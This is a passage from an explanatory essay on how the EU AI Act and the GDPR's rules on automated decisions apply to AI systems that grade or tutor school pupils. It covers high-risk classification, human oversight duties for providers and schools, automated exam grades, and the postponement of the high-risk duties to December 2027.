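A provider that relies on the draft depends on the Commission's narrow reading. If the Court of Justice decided that choosing the next exercise was a form of evaluating learning outcomes, the exemptions wouldn't help the provider, because the tutor chooses the exercise by analysing the pupil's performance.

A general chatbot is probably not high-risk when Tom's teacher asks it for comments on his drawing of evaporation, for two separate reasons. Its provider hasn't designed or sold it for evaluating learning outcomes, and the comments are formative. The first reason would be weaker if the provider advertised the chatbot for marking exams, because promotional material helps to define the intended purpose.

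The second reason no longer applies if the teacher asks for a mark that counts. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk can become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. This could happen to a school that adopted a general chatbot for final grades. It is unclear whether a single request from one teacher would be enough. The 2026 amendment requires the original company to give a new provider information and technical access, unless the company has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty by ruling out exam marking in its terms, leaving the school with requirements that it is very unlikely to be able to meet alone.

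The Act classifies a chatbot by what it's for, not by whether its comments are right. A chatbot that made as many mistakes as the one in the study of particle drawings could therefore still fall outside the high-risk category.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 mainly governs how providers design high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

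- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, schools and exam boards must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor how the system works, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They must also tell students if the system makes or assists decisions about them.

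Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This could make a school responsible for poor photographs of handwritten exams. If a scanner misses faint pencil marks, letting a teacher override the grade solves only part of the problem.

Neither article demands review of every output. Article 14 requires such a check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must normally verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could evidently have written a similar rule for education, but they didn't.

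Under the Act, an exam board could let AI mark 10,000 scripts and have examiners check a random 1,000. England's rule against using AI as the sole marker would forbid this for regulated qualifications, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 clearly does. The board would still have to show that its oversight matched the risk, which is harder for a final exam than for a weekly quiz. It would also need a way to override any of the 9,000 unchecked marks, and people with enough time and information to do so.

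A provider's instructions can still make review of every output compulsory. If a provider tells schools that a teacher must approve each grade, a school that releases grades automatically breaks those instructions. This gives providers an awkward incentive to write strict instructions, because they move work and some of the responsibility to the school.

The articles deal better with the screen that hid Tom's drawing from his teacher. If the drawing counted towards a grade, a system that showed the teacher only the AI's mark would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, under which overseers should be able to spot when the system is going wrong. The requirement on automation bias is weaker. It concerns staying aware of the bias, so a warning on the screen might satisfy it. It doesn't specifically require hiding the AI's mark until the teacher has chosen one.

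### When a grade is an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It also covers automated processing that doesn't use AI, so it could in principle apply to an exam that a conventional program marks against an answer key.

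Suppose a student needs 50 marks to pass the year, a model gives them 49, and the school records the fail without anyone looking at the script. This would very likely fall under Article 22, because software alone made the decision and the student has to repeat the year. In its draft, the Commission also expects some educational AI systems on the high-risk list to lead to such decisions.

If a teacher reads the script and can change the mark, the decision isn't solely automated. A quick click on an approve button is less likely to count, because European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.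 The ruling was about loans, but a student could make a similar argument about an AI mark that teachers nearly always accept.

Article 22's ban has three exceptions: automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, those that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and those to which the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Because this correction happens on appeal, it helps only students who suspect a mistake.

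A formative comment seldom reaches the threshold. A model may write "add arrows to show where the particles go" without any human involvement, but the comment doesn't change Tom's legal position, and redrawing a few arrows isn't comparable to failing a year. Article 22 would become relevant if software used a series of such judgements to move him automatically to a lower set, since that could affect which courses and exams he could take.

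### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved a delay on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. The European Union published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The duties will now apply to AI systems used in education from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

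The official reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late, many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and companies faced higher costs than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, only in October 2026.

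A company that follows these standards gets a legal presumption that its system complies. Without them, a small firm that sells an essay grader has to work out for itself what level of accuracy or oversight is enough. It might spend heavily on the wrong tests or give up on the product, and neither would help students much.

The objection to the delay is that schools are already using these systems. A student whose work an AI system grades in summer 2027 won't have the Act's high-risk protections, although the grade may matter just as much as one given in summer 2028. The amendment's preamble includes a promise not to reduce the level of protection that the Act seeks. That may hold for the eventual rules, but it doesn't help students in the meantime. The delay also covers duties that hardly depend on technical standards, such as a school's duty to tell students that AI helped to grade their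 exam.

A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. These rules could give an old essay grader an advantage over a safer new one. How much this matters will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, since companies that build on general-purpose models often replace them.

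A few of the Act's rules already apply, including a ban since February 2025 on systems that infer emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. So an AI tutor can't use a webcam to judge whether a pupil is getting frustrated, although frustration was one of the main things the Eedi tutors watched for.

Schools must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems. The Act used to require a sufficient level of literacy, but since the 2026 amendment schools don't have to guarantee any particular level. They must consider the people on whom they use the AI, which could mean showing teachers some of the tool's mistakes next to the pupils' drawings or essays that it misread.

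The Commission's ethical guidelines for teachers give further advice but have no legal force. The original 2022 edition suggests questions for schools to ask before adopting a system, including whether a teacher stays involved while pupils use it and whether teachers can notice anomalies and step in. Unlike the Act's high-risk duties, these questions apply to homework feedback as much as to exams.
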